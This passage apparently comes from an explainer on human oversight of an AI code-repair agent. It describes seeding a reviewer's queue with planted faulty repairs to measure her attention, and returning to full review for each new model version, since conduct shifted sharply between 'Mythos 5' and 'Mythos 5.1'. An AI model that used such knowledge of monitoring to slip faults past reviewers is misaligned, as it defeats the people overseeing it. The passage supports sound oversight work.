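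To test the reviewer, somebody can add 20 faulty repairs to her queue and remove any she misses before they reach users. A reviewer who still catches 75% of faults would almost never catch fewer than ten of the 20, while one who has slipped to 40% would do so about three quarters of the time. The planted faults also make errors more common, which may help her stay attentive. Regularly spending a day repairing programs without the agent would let the programmer and the reviewer practice skills they might otherwise lose.

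The owner should return to full review when a new version of the model arrives, even if it needs fewer hints than the old one. Conduct improved sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The next update could worsen it just as sharply, and the hint gap would not show the change.
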